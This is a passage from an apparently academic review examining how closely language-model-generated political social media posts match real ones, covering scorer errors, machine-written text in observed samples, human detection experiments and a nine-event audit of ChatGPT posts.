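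Two collections of posts can score very differently partly because they are in different languages. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scored Telegram channels and Reddit communities for signs of coordination, such as repeated phrases, low lexical diversity and bursts of posting, separately for each of six geopolitical events. IntelSlava, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, had the highest combined score for four of the events, while Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, had the lowest for all six. Much of that difference arose because Rybar posts in Russian and shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels.

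Gunjan and colleagues' three robustness checks cover sample size, duplicates and the use of medians, but do not include a baseline that compares one collection of observed posts with another. The larger gaps they report are probably well above any reasonable baseline. The small gaps are harder to interpret, because they could be no larger than the differences between two platforms discussing the same event.

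### Errors in the scores

All of these measures depend on scores that may be wrong. A dictionary method such as VADER counts "death" as a negative word, so it can score "death tax" as more negative than "estate tax", although both phrases refer to the same tax and Republicans prefer the first. It can also score sarcastic praise as if it were sincere.

If a scorer makes the same errors in both collections, some of them cancel out in the mean gap, but errors that are more common in one collection do not. Suppose 10% of observed posts are sarcastic, with a true sentiment of −0.6, and the scorer gives each of them +0.6. The observed average is then 0.12 too high. If the language model rarely writes sarcasm, the synthetic average is about right, so the model would appear 0.12 too negative even if it matched the public's true average. Slang and in-jokes can cause the same problem. Unequal errors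 can also distort the variance ratio, since extra random error in the observed scores makes the observed posts look more varied than they are.

Toxicity classifiers are known to give some posts higher scores just for mentioning a social group with a term such as "Muslim" or "gay". Wang and colleagues used a version of the Detoxify classifier designed to avoid this. Gunjan and colleagues used toxic-bert, the original version without that correction, so their toxicity results for discussions of race or religion deserve extra caution. Other measures are also imprecise. The hostility score that Wang and colleagues used agrees with expert judgements 74% of the time, and their measure of political slant correlates only modestly with seven other classifiers.

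Researchers can test for this by having people label a few hundred posts from each collection without knowing which are synthetic, then checking whether the scorer's error rates differ between the collections. A single overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because the scorer could be accurate on synthetic posts and poor on observed ones.

### Machine-written posts in the observed sample

Observed posts can include text from language models, so it matters how common such text is. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* that 1.37% of 24.7 million tweets about the 2024 US election, posted from July to September 2024, contained such text. They trained a detector on tweets from the 2020 election and on imitations of those tweets by four models, including GPT-4o. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for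 both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1.

That is a good score, but even a small rate of false alarms matters when the thing being counted is rare. If a detector flags a share q of posts, catches a share s of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share is

(q − f) / (s − f).

If a detector flags 1.37% of posts (q) and catches 95% of machine-written posts (s), the true share of machine-written posts is about 1.4% if the detector never flags human posts, but only 0.4% if it wrongly flags 1% of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) shows a corrected estimate alongside the raw share of pages that its detector flagged. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, found increasing amounts of machine-written text in data from the 2024 election.

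*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. In the political forum r/politics, the share of machine-written comments peaked at 1.28% in September 2023, while a few other communities reached 8 or 9% in some months. These estimates are cautious because the researchers counted only comments that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share. They also excluded comments of fewer than 250 tokens, which removed about three-quarters of the total. The detector, Fast-DetectGPT, may miss text from some models, since *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that GPT-4o was the only model it could reliably detect in Reddit comments.

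More recent figures are higher, though they come from companies that sell detectors. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero flagged about 5% of Reddit posts and 13% of X posts that users of its browser extension scanned between July and October 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives figures for April to June 2026 from Pangram, a rival company. Among posts of 50 to 250 words, 3% on Reddit and 9% on X were fully machine-written; among longer posts, the shares were 13% and 29%. People who install an AI detector may not see typical feeds, and neither company looked specifically at political posts.

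Model-written posts among the observed ones can make synthetic posts look more realistic than they are. If a share c of the observed posts has the same distribution as the synthetic ones, total variation shrinks by exactly that share. The total variation of 0.6 in the example would fall to 0.59 with Chen and colleagues' 1.37%, a negligible change, and to 0.52 with 13%. The real effect could be smaller, because people who post with a model's help may edit the text or use different prompts from the researcher's.

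Removing every post that a detector flags can make human posts look less like synthetic ones than they are, because the detector also flags some human posts that resemble machine writing. These mistakes may affect some groups more than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other Reddit posts. Reporting the comparison both with and without the flagged posts is safer.

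Another option is to use posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Six of Gunjan and colleagues' nine events took place entirely or almost entirely before then, so machine-written text probably had little effect on those benchmarks. However, political discussion may have changed since. Wang and colleagues found that comments on r/politics became more ideologically polarised but less toxic in the three months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same period a year earlier. They attribute this to ChatGPT, partly because it changed norms among people who didn't use it. La Cava and colleagues estimated that few comments on the same forum were machine-written, so a large direct effect seems unlikely unless their detector missed most machine-written comments.

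## If readers cannot tell the posts apart, is the simulation accurate?

The simulation may still be inaccurate, because a difference too small to notice in one post can be obvious in a large collection. Researchers still often use tests with human readers as evidence that synthetic posts are realistic, and a recent test covered the kind of discussion that political scientists simulate.

### Posts about the 2024 presidential debate

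In November 2026, researchers at Georgetown University published a study of political posts in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026) reports that, across two experiments, 1,122 participants saw pairs of posts about the 2024 US presidential debate and chose the one they thought a machine had written. The researchers used 696 posts from users of several platforms and 1,690 that AI generated to imitate such posts. Participants chose correctly in 58.6% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. They did relatively well on TikTok posts and relatively badly on posts from X.

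Participants were also more likely to judge a post human if its tone was negative. There is some basis for this, since developers train assistants to be agreeable, but it can make a bad simulation look good. Suppose that 60% of real posts are negative and a model writes only negative ones. A reader compares one real post with one synthetic post, picks the negative one as human, and guesses if both are negative. Both are negative in 60% of pairs, and the reader is right in half of those and wrong in the other 40% of pairs, so the reader identifies the synthetic post only 30% of the time. The synthetic posts seem more human than the real ones, although the share of negative posts is 40 percentage points too high.

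Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that people use predictable rules to spot machine writing, and that these rules can be used to generate text that readers judge more human than text written by people. Dolan (2026), in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, reports a similar result from 948 British adults, who judged GPT-4 Turbo's answers to debate questions more authentic than the politicians' own. If the model had matched the politicians, the two sets of answers should have scored about the same.

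### Were the "human" posts written by humans?

In SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, criticised the PNAS study. He mainly objected that the researchers assumed people had written the posts they collected from social media. They relied on Botometer, a tool that estimates whether an account is automated, and he cited three papers that question its reliability. Even a perfect version of the tool would miss machine-written text that people post from their own accounts. He also thought it naive to test automatic detection by asking a language model whether a person had written a text.

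He is right that nobody knows who wrote the posts, but this probably has little effect on the main result. When a machine wrote both posts in a pair, participants could do no better than guess. If that was true of a share c of the pairs, then their accuracy on the remaining pairs, a, satisfies

0.586 = (1 − c) × a + c × 0.5.

If machines had written 1.37% of the "human" posts, the share Chen and colleagues estimated for election tweets in the summer of 2024, participants would have been right about 58.7% of the genuine pairs. At the 13% that GPTZero flagged on X in 2026, they would have been right about 59.9%. Even if machines had written half of the "human" posts, that figure would have been only about 67%.

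*When Detection Fails* (2025) largely avoids contaminated samples by using 11,000 tweets from before March 2022. The tweets cover eleven divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the MAGA movement. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models from Meta. Its 250 participants judged posts from fine-tuned models correctly 54% of the time, so readers' poor performance doesn't depend on contamination.

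Machine-written posts in the "human" sample could also affect the comparison between TikTok and X. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already* (2024) covers 2.4 million posts on three platforms from January 2022 to October 2024, and reports that machine-written text increased by very different amounts on each. If the "human" posts from X included more of it than those from TikTok, participants would do worse on X for that reason alone. The effect would again be small, because when accuracy is near 60%, an extra five percentage points of machine-written posts lowers it by only half a point.

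### Judging whole discussions

A reader might notice more in a conversation than in a single post, for instance that everyone agrees or that every comment has the same structure. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Reddit discussions in *The Collective Turing Test*. They chose 16 posts from December 2023, late enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and collected the first 20 comments on each. They then had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write replacement comments.

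The models wrote one comment at a time. Each time, a fresh copy of the model received the original post, all the synthetic comments so far, and an instruction to reply to a particular comment in about as many words as the real user had written. The prompt also included an instruction to behave like a Reddit user, but no persona or examples. The synthetic discussion therefore had the same pattern of replies as the real one and comments of about the same length.

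In May 2025, participants saw the two versions side by side in a copy of Reddit's layout and chose the one they thought was human. Each participant judged six pairs, with 1 to 16 comments shown per discussion. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants. Participants chose correctly 61% of the time overall, 66% when the model was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama 3 70B. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama's writing is less polished and that its training data probably included more social media.

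The paper also points out that participants mistook the synthetic discussion for the real one 39% of the time, more than the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. That standard is generous, because Turing's figure was a prediction about people who could question the machine for five minutes, whereas these participants could only read. Someone guessing at random between two discussions would be wrong 50% of the time.

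The researchers asked participants how they had recognised the synthetic discussions, and analysed the answers of the 58 who got at least 80% right. Of these answers, 82.5% mentioned style, such as tone, formality or missing slang. About a fifth mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement between users. Some complained that the synthetic comments were longer, although the lengths were about the same. But the 58 may not have been especially skilled. If all 203 participants had the same 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 51 of them would get at least five out of six right by luck.

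This test has two limits for anyone simulating political discussion. First, its topics included food, sport, health and relationships, but not politics, and the researchers warn that excessive agreement could undermine simulations of disagreement or polarisation. Second, the models got the length of every comment and the pattern of replies from a real discussion. A researcher simulating an event that hasn't happened has no such discussion to copy, and without set lengths, models can vary the length of their comments far too little, as they did in Gunjan and colleagues' data.

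Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Llama 3 70B over GPT-4o for simulating natural interaction. Their result supports this if the simulation only has to produce believable conversation, but it doesn't show that Llama would reproduce the real balance of opinions.

### How a difference can be hidden in one post and obvious in 400

Suppose a program scores every post for hostility. The scores of real posts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The scores of model-written posts follow a bell curve of the same width, but their average is 0.2σ higher, so Cohen's d is 0.2.

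Someone who knows both curves now receives the score of one post, which is equally likely to come from either collection. The best rule is to call the post synthetic if its score is above the midpoint between the two averages, since the synthetic curve is the higher one there. The midpoint is 0.1σ from each average. The rule is therefore right about a synthetic post unless its score is more than 0.1σ below the synthetic average. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The probability of being right is

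Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54.

By symmetry, it is the same for an observed post, so the best possible guess is right 54% of the time.

Next, the same person receives the average score of 400 independent posts, all from one collection. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum has a variance of 400σ². Dividing the sum by 400 divides its variance by 400², which leaves σ²/400, or a standard deviation of σ/20 = 0.05σ. The midpoint is still 0.1σ from each average, but that distance is now two standard deviations instead of a tenth of one. The probability of being right is

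Φ(2) ≈ 0.98.

For n posts, the general formula is Φ(d√n / 2).

| Number of posts averaged | Best possible accuracy when d = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

The calculation depends on the posts being independent. If every pair of posts in a collection had a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because they responded to the same news, the variance of the average would be about five times as large, and accuracy with 400 posts would fall from 98% to 81%.

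A difference of this size can matter for research. Suppose the researcher counts a post as extremely hostile if its score is at least two standard deviations above the observed average. About 2.3% of observed posts and 3.6% of synthetic ones would qualify, so the simulation would overstate the share of extremely hostile posts by more than half.

Differences in spread can be just as hard to see in single posts. If real and synthetic posts had the same average but the synthetic standard deviation was 20% smaller, the best guess about whether one post was real or synthetic would be right about 55% of the time. Averaging more posts wouldn't help, because the averages are equal, but readers could identify the source from the standard deviation of 400 independent posts more than 99% of the time.

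The same reasoning applies to the experiments, adjusted for participants seeing posts in pairs. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2σ, so a reader who always calls the higher-scoring post synthetic is right with probability Φ(d/√2). For a d of 0.2 this is 56%, the same as participants' accuracy with Llama 3 70B. The PNAS study's 58.6% corresponds to a d of about 0.31. If the two collections in that study differed by that much on one score, averaging the scores of 400 independent posts from one of them would identify it correctly 99.9% of the time. The true difference could well be larger, since readers miss some useful cues and rely on some misleading ones.

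People don't seem to combine evidence across comments as well as an ideal reader would. With a d of 0.2 per comment, an ideal reader's accuracy on pairs would rise from 56% for one comment to 71% for 16 independent ones. But Bouleimen and colleagues found no significant overall effect of thread length on accuracy. Accuracy was highest at 8 comments, the only length that differed significantly from a single comment, and was close to chance at 16. Participants may have lost concentration. Comments in one thread also aren't independent, so 16 of them contain less information than 16 independent ones would.

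### What readers' judgements can establish

These experiments are good evidence that synthetic posts can pass as human, and therefore that people could use them to deceive. Georgetown's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls human judgement "only a limited defense" against machine-written political content.

Experiments in which people join the discussion support this conclusion. University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes three four-day rounds of political discussion between people and bots on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to X. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but were wrong 58% of the time when asked to identify them. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with over 1,000 people. They were also bad at identifying bots,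 but machine-written posts could still make them uneasy. Asking readers only whether a human or a machine wrote a post may therefore miss something they notice.

For researchers who want to simulate a public, a reader test is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. If readers easily recognise the synthetic posts, those posts must differ from real ones in some way, and readers' comments may suggest how. Passing only shows that the model has met a low standard. In *Can Humans Tell*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts written by six language models. Participants couldn't reliably tell these texts from human writing, even when the model had as few as 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When large and small models all pass, the test can't help a researcher choose between them.

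Readers who see one or two posts also cannot judge most of what a political scientist would want to measure. They can't tell what share of the collection supports each candidate, how many posts are extreme, or whether the same argument appears in a thousand other posts. Cirulli and colleagues found the missing opposition in GPT-4's Reddit comments only by counting stances across whole forums. Trained detectors can pick up cues that readers miss, but they too are more useful when a researcher combines their results. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into streams of real posts and ran a detector on each message. Grouping the results by user, time and topic revealed small artificial campaigns.

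## How far do synthetic posts differ across elections, protests and crises?

ChatGPT's posts about the 2024 US presidential election were far more negative than observed ones, but the average sentiment of its COVID-19 posts was close to that of observed ones. Gunjan and colleagues published these results in May 2026 in their comparison of nine events, and concluded that synthetic posts are more negative and more alike than observed ones. This is true of most of the events but not all, and their explanation for the differences between events fits their results poorly.

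### What the researchers compared

The nine events are:

- the COVID-19 pandemic;
- the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests;
- the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections;
- the January 6 attack on the US Capitol;
- the 2022 midterm elections;
- the 2022 Supreme Court ruling in *Dobbs*, which overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion;
- a shooting in Utah in September 2025;
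- the US-Iran war of early 2026.

The collections differ greatly in size. Posts about the war make up 48% of the observed posts, while only 5,257 are about the Utah shooting. The synthetic collections range from 6,000 posts for the shooting to 200,000 for the war.

The researchers gave ChatGPT descriptions of the events and had it write the synthetic posts, using its ordinary interface and default settings. They then removed malformed outputs and duplicates.

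The collections were compared along four dimensions. Emotional intensity covers sentiment and toxicity, structural regularity covers length and punctuation, and lexical-ideological framing covers distinctive vocabulary. The fourth, cross-event dependency, is how much the differences in the other three vary between events. It is measured with the Caricature Gap, the absolute difference between the synthetic and observed averages.

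### Sentiment

On VADER's sentiment scale from −1 to +1, observed posts average 0.018 overall, which is almost neutral, and synthetic posts average −0.215. The table lists the events from the largest Caricature Gap to the smallest. The variance ratios are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Event | Observed average | Synthetic average | Cohen's d | Variance ratio (synthetic/observed) |
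|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election | 0.067 | −0.412 | −0.98 | 0.72 |
| 2020 election | 0.012 | −0.360 | −0.77 | 0.70 |
| January 6 attack | −0.017 | −0.382 | −0.85 | 1.15 |
| US-Iran war | −0.180 | −0.467 | −0.61 | 0.78 |
| Utah shooting | −0.035 | −0.262 | −0.47 | 0.57 |
| Black Lives Matter protests | −0.077 | −0.285 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2022 midterms | 0.065 | −0.080 | −0.29 | 0.72 |
| *Dobbs* ruling | 0.053 | 0.154 | +0.22 | 0.48 |
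| COVID-19 | 0.078 | 0.015 | −0.14 | 0.59 |

For the 2024 election, the standard deviations are 0.528 for observed posts and 0.448 for synthetic ones. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √((0.528² + 0.448²) / 2) ≈ 0.490, and

d = (−0.412 − 0.067) / 0.490 ≈ −0.98.

If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, about 84% of the synthetic posts would be more negative than the average real post.

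Average sentiment varied more between events in the synthetic posts than in the observed ones. Observed averages range from −0.180 to 0.078, while synthetic averages range from −0.467 to 0.154, a span more than twice as wide. A researcher comparing events using the synthetic posts would conclude that Americans discussed *Dobbs* fairly positively and the 2024 election very negatively, although the observed averages for the two are nearly identical.

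Sentiment also varied less among synthetic posts than among observed ones for eight of the nine events. The difference was greatest for the Black Lives Matter protests, where the synthetic posts had less than a third of the observed variance. The exception was January 6, with a standard deviation of 0.441 for synthetic posts and 0.411 for observed ones. Gunjan and colleagues describe the synthetic scores as tightly clustered across all nine events, which is inconsistent with their own figures for January 6.

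### How pooling hides errors in toxicity

Toxicity seems to match almost perfectly when the researchers combine all the events, but the match disappears when they separate them.

| Event | Observed average | Synthetic average | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 0.082 | 0.079 | −0.02 |
| 2024 election | 0.082 | 0.313 | +0.82 |
| January 6 attack | 0.095 | 0.188 | +0.38 |
| US-Iran war | 0.140 | 0.038 | −0.53 |
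| *Dobbs* ruling | 0.093 | 0.003 | −0.59 |
| Black Lives Matter protests | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.75 |

The synthetic posts were more toxic than the observed posts for four events and less toxic for five, so the differences nearly cancel, averaging about −0.006. Ignoring direction, the average difference is 0.093, which is larger than the average toxicity of the observed posts.

The synthetic protest posts contained practically no abuse. Their toxicity scores average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the average squared score is 0.002² + 0.005², or about 0.00003. A post that scores above 0.5 has a squared score above 0.25, so at most about one synthetic post in 7,000 can have scored that high, even allowing for rounding. The classifier's bias against posts that mention certain social groups probably doesn't explain the gap between real and synthetic posts, because ChatGPT's posts about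 these protests presumably mention Black people too.

Pooling events also makes the narrowing in sentiment look smaller. Across all posts together, the variance of synthetic posts is 77% of that of observed posts, but their average variance within events is only 64% of the observed average. The pooled figure is higher because ChatGPT gave different events very different average tones, even though its posts about any one event were usually too similar in tone.

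The overall averages also depend on how the researchers weighted the events. The observed sentiment average of 0.018 equals the plain average of eight events, leaving out the US-Iran war. Weighting every observed post equally would lower it to about −0.08, because nearly half of the posts are about the war and that event has the most negative average. The gap between the observed and synthetic averages would hardly change, since the synthetic average would also fall.

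### Length

Synthetic posts averaged 23.1 words and observed posts 32.2. Gunjan and colleagues put more emphasis on the standard deviation, which was about five times as large for observed posts (55.9 words) as for synthetic ones (11.3 words).

The difference is smaller on measures that very long posts affect less. The median length was 21 words for synthetic posts and 23 for observed ones, with interquartile ranges of 15 and 26 words. The synthetic range was therefore 42% narrower, a substantial difference but much less than fivefold.

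| Event | Platforms | Observed SD (words) | Synthetic SD (words) | Difference in average (words) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 midterms | Twitter | 100.3 | 10.9 | −31.4 | −0.44 |
| US-Iran war | YouTube | 78.3 | 11.1 | −20.6 | −0.34 |
| 2024 election | Twitter, Telegram, Reddit | 65.4 | 9.6 | −13.3 | −0.28 |
| COVID-19 | Twitter | 12.0 | 7.3 | −7.5 | −0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter protests | Twitter | 13.6 | 7.5 | −3.9 | −0.36 |
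| January 6 attack | Twitter, Telegram | 52.4 | 3.8 | −1.1 | −0.03 |
| *Dobbs* ruling | Twitter | 12.9 | 9.6 | +0.6 | +0.06 |

Much of the fivefold difference seems to come from differences between platforms. For COVID-19, the protests and *Dobbs*, all the observed posts came from Twitter while it still limited most posts to 280 characters. Their standard deviations were only 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as those of the synthetic posts. The biggest differences were in collections that include longer text from Telegram, Reddit or YouTube.

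Gunjan and colleagues list Twitter as the only source of the midterms collection, but its posts average 54.75 words, with a standard deviation of 100. Those figures are not plausible for tweets from 2022, because a tweet of 280 characters holds roughly 50 words of ordinary English. The collection may include another platform, or the researchers may have joined some tweets together. Its length results are unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

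The gap in length between synthetic and observed tweets is largest for the midterms when measured in words, but largest for COVID-19 when standardised as Cohen's d, because the lengths of observed COVID-19 tweets varied so little. The paper describes the COVID-19 effect as the strongest in one passage and the midterms effect as the largest in another.

Real and synthetic posts about January 6 differ in average length by only about one word, a difference Gunjan and colleagues call negligible. However, the standard deviation of length is almost 14 times as large for the real posts, because ChatGPT almost never wrote a very short or very long one.

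### Vocabulary

The observed posts used more names, colloquial expressions and details specific to an event. The synthetic posts more often used abstract or dramatic ideological language.

The evidence on vocabulary is harder to weigh than the results for sentiment and length. The researchers give no overall measure of the difference, so we can't rank the events or tell whether two collections of real posts would differ as much. They also collected the real posts by keyword, which made concrete terms more common in them.

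### Do decentralised events diverge most?

Gunjan and colleagues group the events by the kind of discussion they expected each to produce. They describe elections and court rulings as institutional events with relatively formal discussion, and protests, shootings and international conflicts as faster and more decentralised. They conclude that ChatGPT's posts usually differ more from real posts for the decentralised events.

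The sentiment results don't support this. The three largest gaps are for the two presidential elections and January 6, while the Utah shooting ranks fifth and the Black Lives Matter protests sixth. In one passage the researchers describe election discussion as rapid and decentralised, which would fit these results better but conflicts with their own classification.

The classification also includes the researchers' ratings of how varied they expected each discussion to be, and this part fits the sentiment gaps better. The three events rated "medium" (COVID-19, *Dobbs* and the midterms) have the three smallest gaps, which would happen once in 84 times if the ratings and gaps were unrelated. That is fairly strong evidence of a link if the researchers settled the ratings before seeing the results, but much weaker if they did so afterwards.

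The ratings don't match how varied the observed posts were, at least in sentiment. The researchers rated January 6 "high", but its sentiment has the lowest standard deviation of the nine events, while the midterms, rated "medium", have the third highest. Across all nine events, the rank correlation between the spread of observed sentiment and the size of the gap is practically zero, at about −0.08. Something other than variety in the real discussion probably explains why some gaps are larger.

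The Utah shooting is also hard to classify. Gunjan and colleagues call it a local violent event, but the place and dates fit the killing of Charlie Kirk, a prominent conservative activist, at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, which *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) summarises. *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026) describes a public reaction centred on partisanship and ideological conflict, so little of the discussion was local.

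The events seem to group differently by toxicity. Synthetic posts were more toxic than the observed ones for the three elections and January 6, when supporters of the losing candidate tried to overturn an election. They were less toxic for every other event, including the Utah shooting (d = −0.50), so partisan conflict alone doesn't seem to explain the excess toxicity. ChatGPT may exaggerate hostility specifically in contests between candidates. But this pattern, too, was identified only after the results were known, and the prompts could have produced it.

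### Prompts, platforms and sampling

The researchers changed more than the event between comparisons. Only some prompts gave ChatGPT a political role. If the 2024 election prompts asked for committed partisans and the COVID-19 prompts asked for ordinary posts, the instructions alone might explain why one gap is more than seven times the other. Gunjan and colleagues suggest that formal, legal wording in the *Dobbs* prompts made those posts more positive. They also don't specify in the published protocol which of the two ChatGPT versions wrote about which event. To isolate the effect of the event, a researcher would need to keep the model, prompt template and platform the same.

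By chance alone, two random samples of 1,500 observed posts would typically differ by about 0.015 in average sentiment and 0.006 in average toxicity. Only the gaps in length for January 6 and *Dobbs* are small enough to be due to chance.

Average sentiment can differ between platforms by more than the largest Caricature Gap for sentiment, which is 0.48. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) also used VADER and found that average sentiment was typically between 0.20 and 0.40 on Reddit and between −0.20 and −0.35 on Telegram, a difference of 0.40 to 0.75. At the midpoints of those ranges, if a fifth of a sample came from Telegram instead of Reddit, its average would fall by about 0.12, which is more than the gap for COVID-19 or *Dobbs*.

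The platform mix didn't necessarily cause the sentiment gaps. For the Black Lives Matter protests, for example, every observed post came from Twitter and the gap was still 0.21. But the observed posts about both presidential elections came from three platforms, while the synthetic posts were in a general social-media style. If the researchers had combined the platforms in other proportions, the gaps for these elections could have been considerably larger or smaller.

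*Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) reports average toxicity on Reddit and on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, which allows a rough comparison. Posts about conflict between the parties averaged 0.25 on Truth Social and 0.21 on Reddit, and posts about racial politics averaged 0.33 on Truth Social and 0.37 on Reddit. The Caricature Gaps for the midterms (0.037), the 2020 election (0.030) and COVID-19 (0.021) are no larger than these differences of 0.04. The other six gaps are at least twice as large, including 0.15 for the Black Lives Matter protests and 0.23 for the 2024 election.

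### What the robustness checks can show

The sentiment and toxicity gaps stayed the same when Gunjan and colleagues compared equal samples of 1,500 posts, but their main results may also come from samples of that size.

The confidence intervals suggest that the main results used only 1,500 posts from each collection. For the 2024 election, the 95% interval for the difference in sentiment runs from −0.514 to −0.442, or about 0.036 on either side of the middle, which is the width that samples of this size would produce. With all 277,669 posts about that election, it should extend only about 0.004 on either side. If the check used the same posts as the main results, it could not have produced different gaps.

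A random sample of 1,500 is enough to estimate an average well, so the sample size doesn't undermine the large gaps. But the total of 1.8 million posts makes the results look more precise than they are.

The researchers report the effect of removing duplicates for six of the nine events, and the largest change in a sentiment gap was about 0.006, for *Dobbs*. They had already removed duplicates from the synthetic posts, so this check mainly tests whether repeated observed posts affected the results. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT originally repeated itself. The third check, which used medians and interquartile ranges for length, is the most informative because it confirms the narrowing but shows that the standard deviation exaggerates it.

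The researchers warn that other prompts, settings or models could change the gaps, and that the Utah and US-Iran collections are less comparable with the rest. They treat their explanations as hypotheses. Because the study covers only nine events, they use the comparison of event types to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

### Do other simulations and newer models differ in the same way?

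Nobody appears to have repeated the audit directly, but other studies from 2026 cover some of the same events, of which the end of *Roe v. Wade* is the best covered. In *ScioMind*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated a debate about it among users with personalities and memories. Only 33% of the simulated messages were negative, compared with 97% of a sample of tweets. Fear and anger accounted for 29% of the simulated messages and 95% of the tweets. Only one topic was among the ten most common in both collections.

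Gunjan and colleagues' nine-event study also found that synthetic posts about *Dobbs* were too positive, but the two studies' measurements of real opinion are hard to reconcile. The real tweets in the nine-event study averaged close to neutral, while those in *ScioMind* were almost all negative. Different scoring methods probably explain part of this, since *ScioMind* classed none of its tweets as neutral. Its percentages are also consistent with a sample of only about 200 tweets. The size of the gap between synthetic and real posts about *Dobbs* is therefore very uncertain.

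Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, also found too little anger. They had GPT-4o-mini respond to the ruling as 537 American and Canadian personas, and compared the emotions in its responses with reactions such as "Angry" and "Haha" that Facebook users gave to related links. Adding moral values, personality traits and emotional cues to the prompts reduced the average anger score from 0.227 to 0.100 and sharply increased fear and sadness. The personas reproduced some broad patterns, such as less anger among older people. But right-leaning Facebook users reacted with more laughter and less anger than left-leaning ones, whereas right-leaning personas mostly just expressed weaker emotions. Clicking a reaction takes less effort than writing a post, so this is only indirect evidence about posts.

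COVID-19 had the smallest sentiment gap in the nine-event study, but newer models had more trouble with it in *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026). Wen, Lim and Ma had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview write one comment on each of 2,194 Reddit posts linking to pandemic news. GPT-5 then classified the attitude and tone of these comments and of 9,947 real ones.

The models' average attitude was about right when the real reaction was negative. When it wasn't, their comments were too negative by 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.65 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the study's attitude scale. This shows a bias towards negativity, because a simulation that was merely imprecise would also tend to be too positive on posts with hostile reactions. Telling the models which Reddit community they were writing for reduced the errors to 0.35 and 0.37.

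The Gemini comments also varied less in tone than the real ones. GPT-5 used 206 different words to describe the tone of the most popular real comment on each post, and between 112 and 139 for each set of synthetic comments. It used 328 for all the real comments, but there were more than four times as many of those as in each synthetic set. Without information about the community, 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments and 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were sarcastic, compared with 22% of the real ones. The newer model was not consistently closer to the real comments than the older one.

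In one example from *PsyMemBehav* (2026), GPT-5.4 continued a real discussion thread, and 56% of its comments took a side, compared with 17% in the real continuation. Comments in favour made up 48% of the model's version and 8.5% of the real one, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. This is only one thread, but it suggests that a newer model can still make a mostly neutral discussion look like a one-sided campaign.

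Unlike the nine-event study, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) also compares real posts from different periods, before and during a war. It used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate 100 Telegram channels from June to August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. A classifier separated synthetic posts from real ones by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96, but separated real posts from that spring and summer with an AUC of only 0.66. The channels' real posts therefore differed much less between the two seasons, despite the war, than the synthetic posts differed from the real ones.

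Their simulation also let the number of posts vary, whereas Gunjan and colleagues chose how many synthetic posts to generate. On the first day of the war, the real channels published 10.6 times as many posts about Gaza or Iran as on a typical day in the previous week. The simulated channels published 2.2 times as many as on their own typical day, partly because they had already been posting about the conflict too often. Over the three months, about 52% of simulated posts were about Gaza or Iran, compared with 27% of real posts.

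## What happens when each synthetic account copies a real person?

When a language model reads a person's past posts, it matches that person's political side more reliably, but it may also take sides far more often than the person does. Nudo and colleagues found this in July 2025 when they had models stand in for 1,186 X users. They call the pattern generative exaggeration, in which a model overproduces a simulated user's most conspicuous traits. Another 2025 study seems to suggest the opposite. When GPT-4 impersonated Reddit users from the time of the 2016 election, its comments hardly ever challenged the forum's favourite candidate.

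### 1,186 users and the tweets they answered

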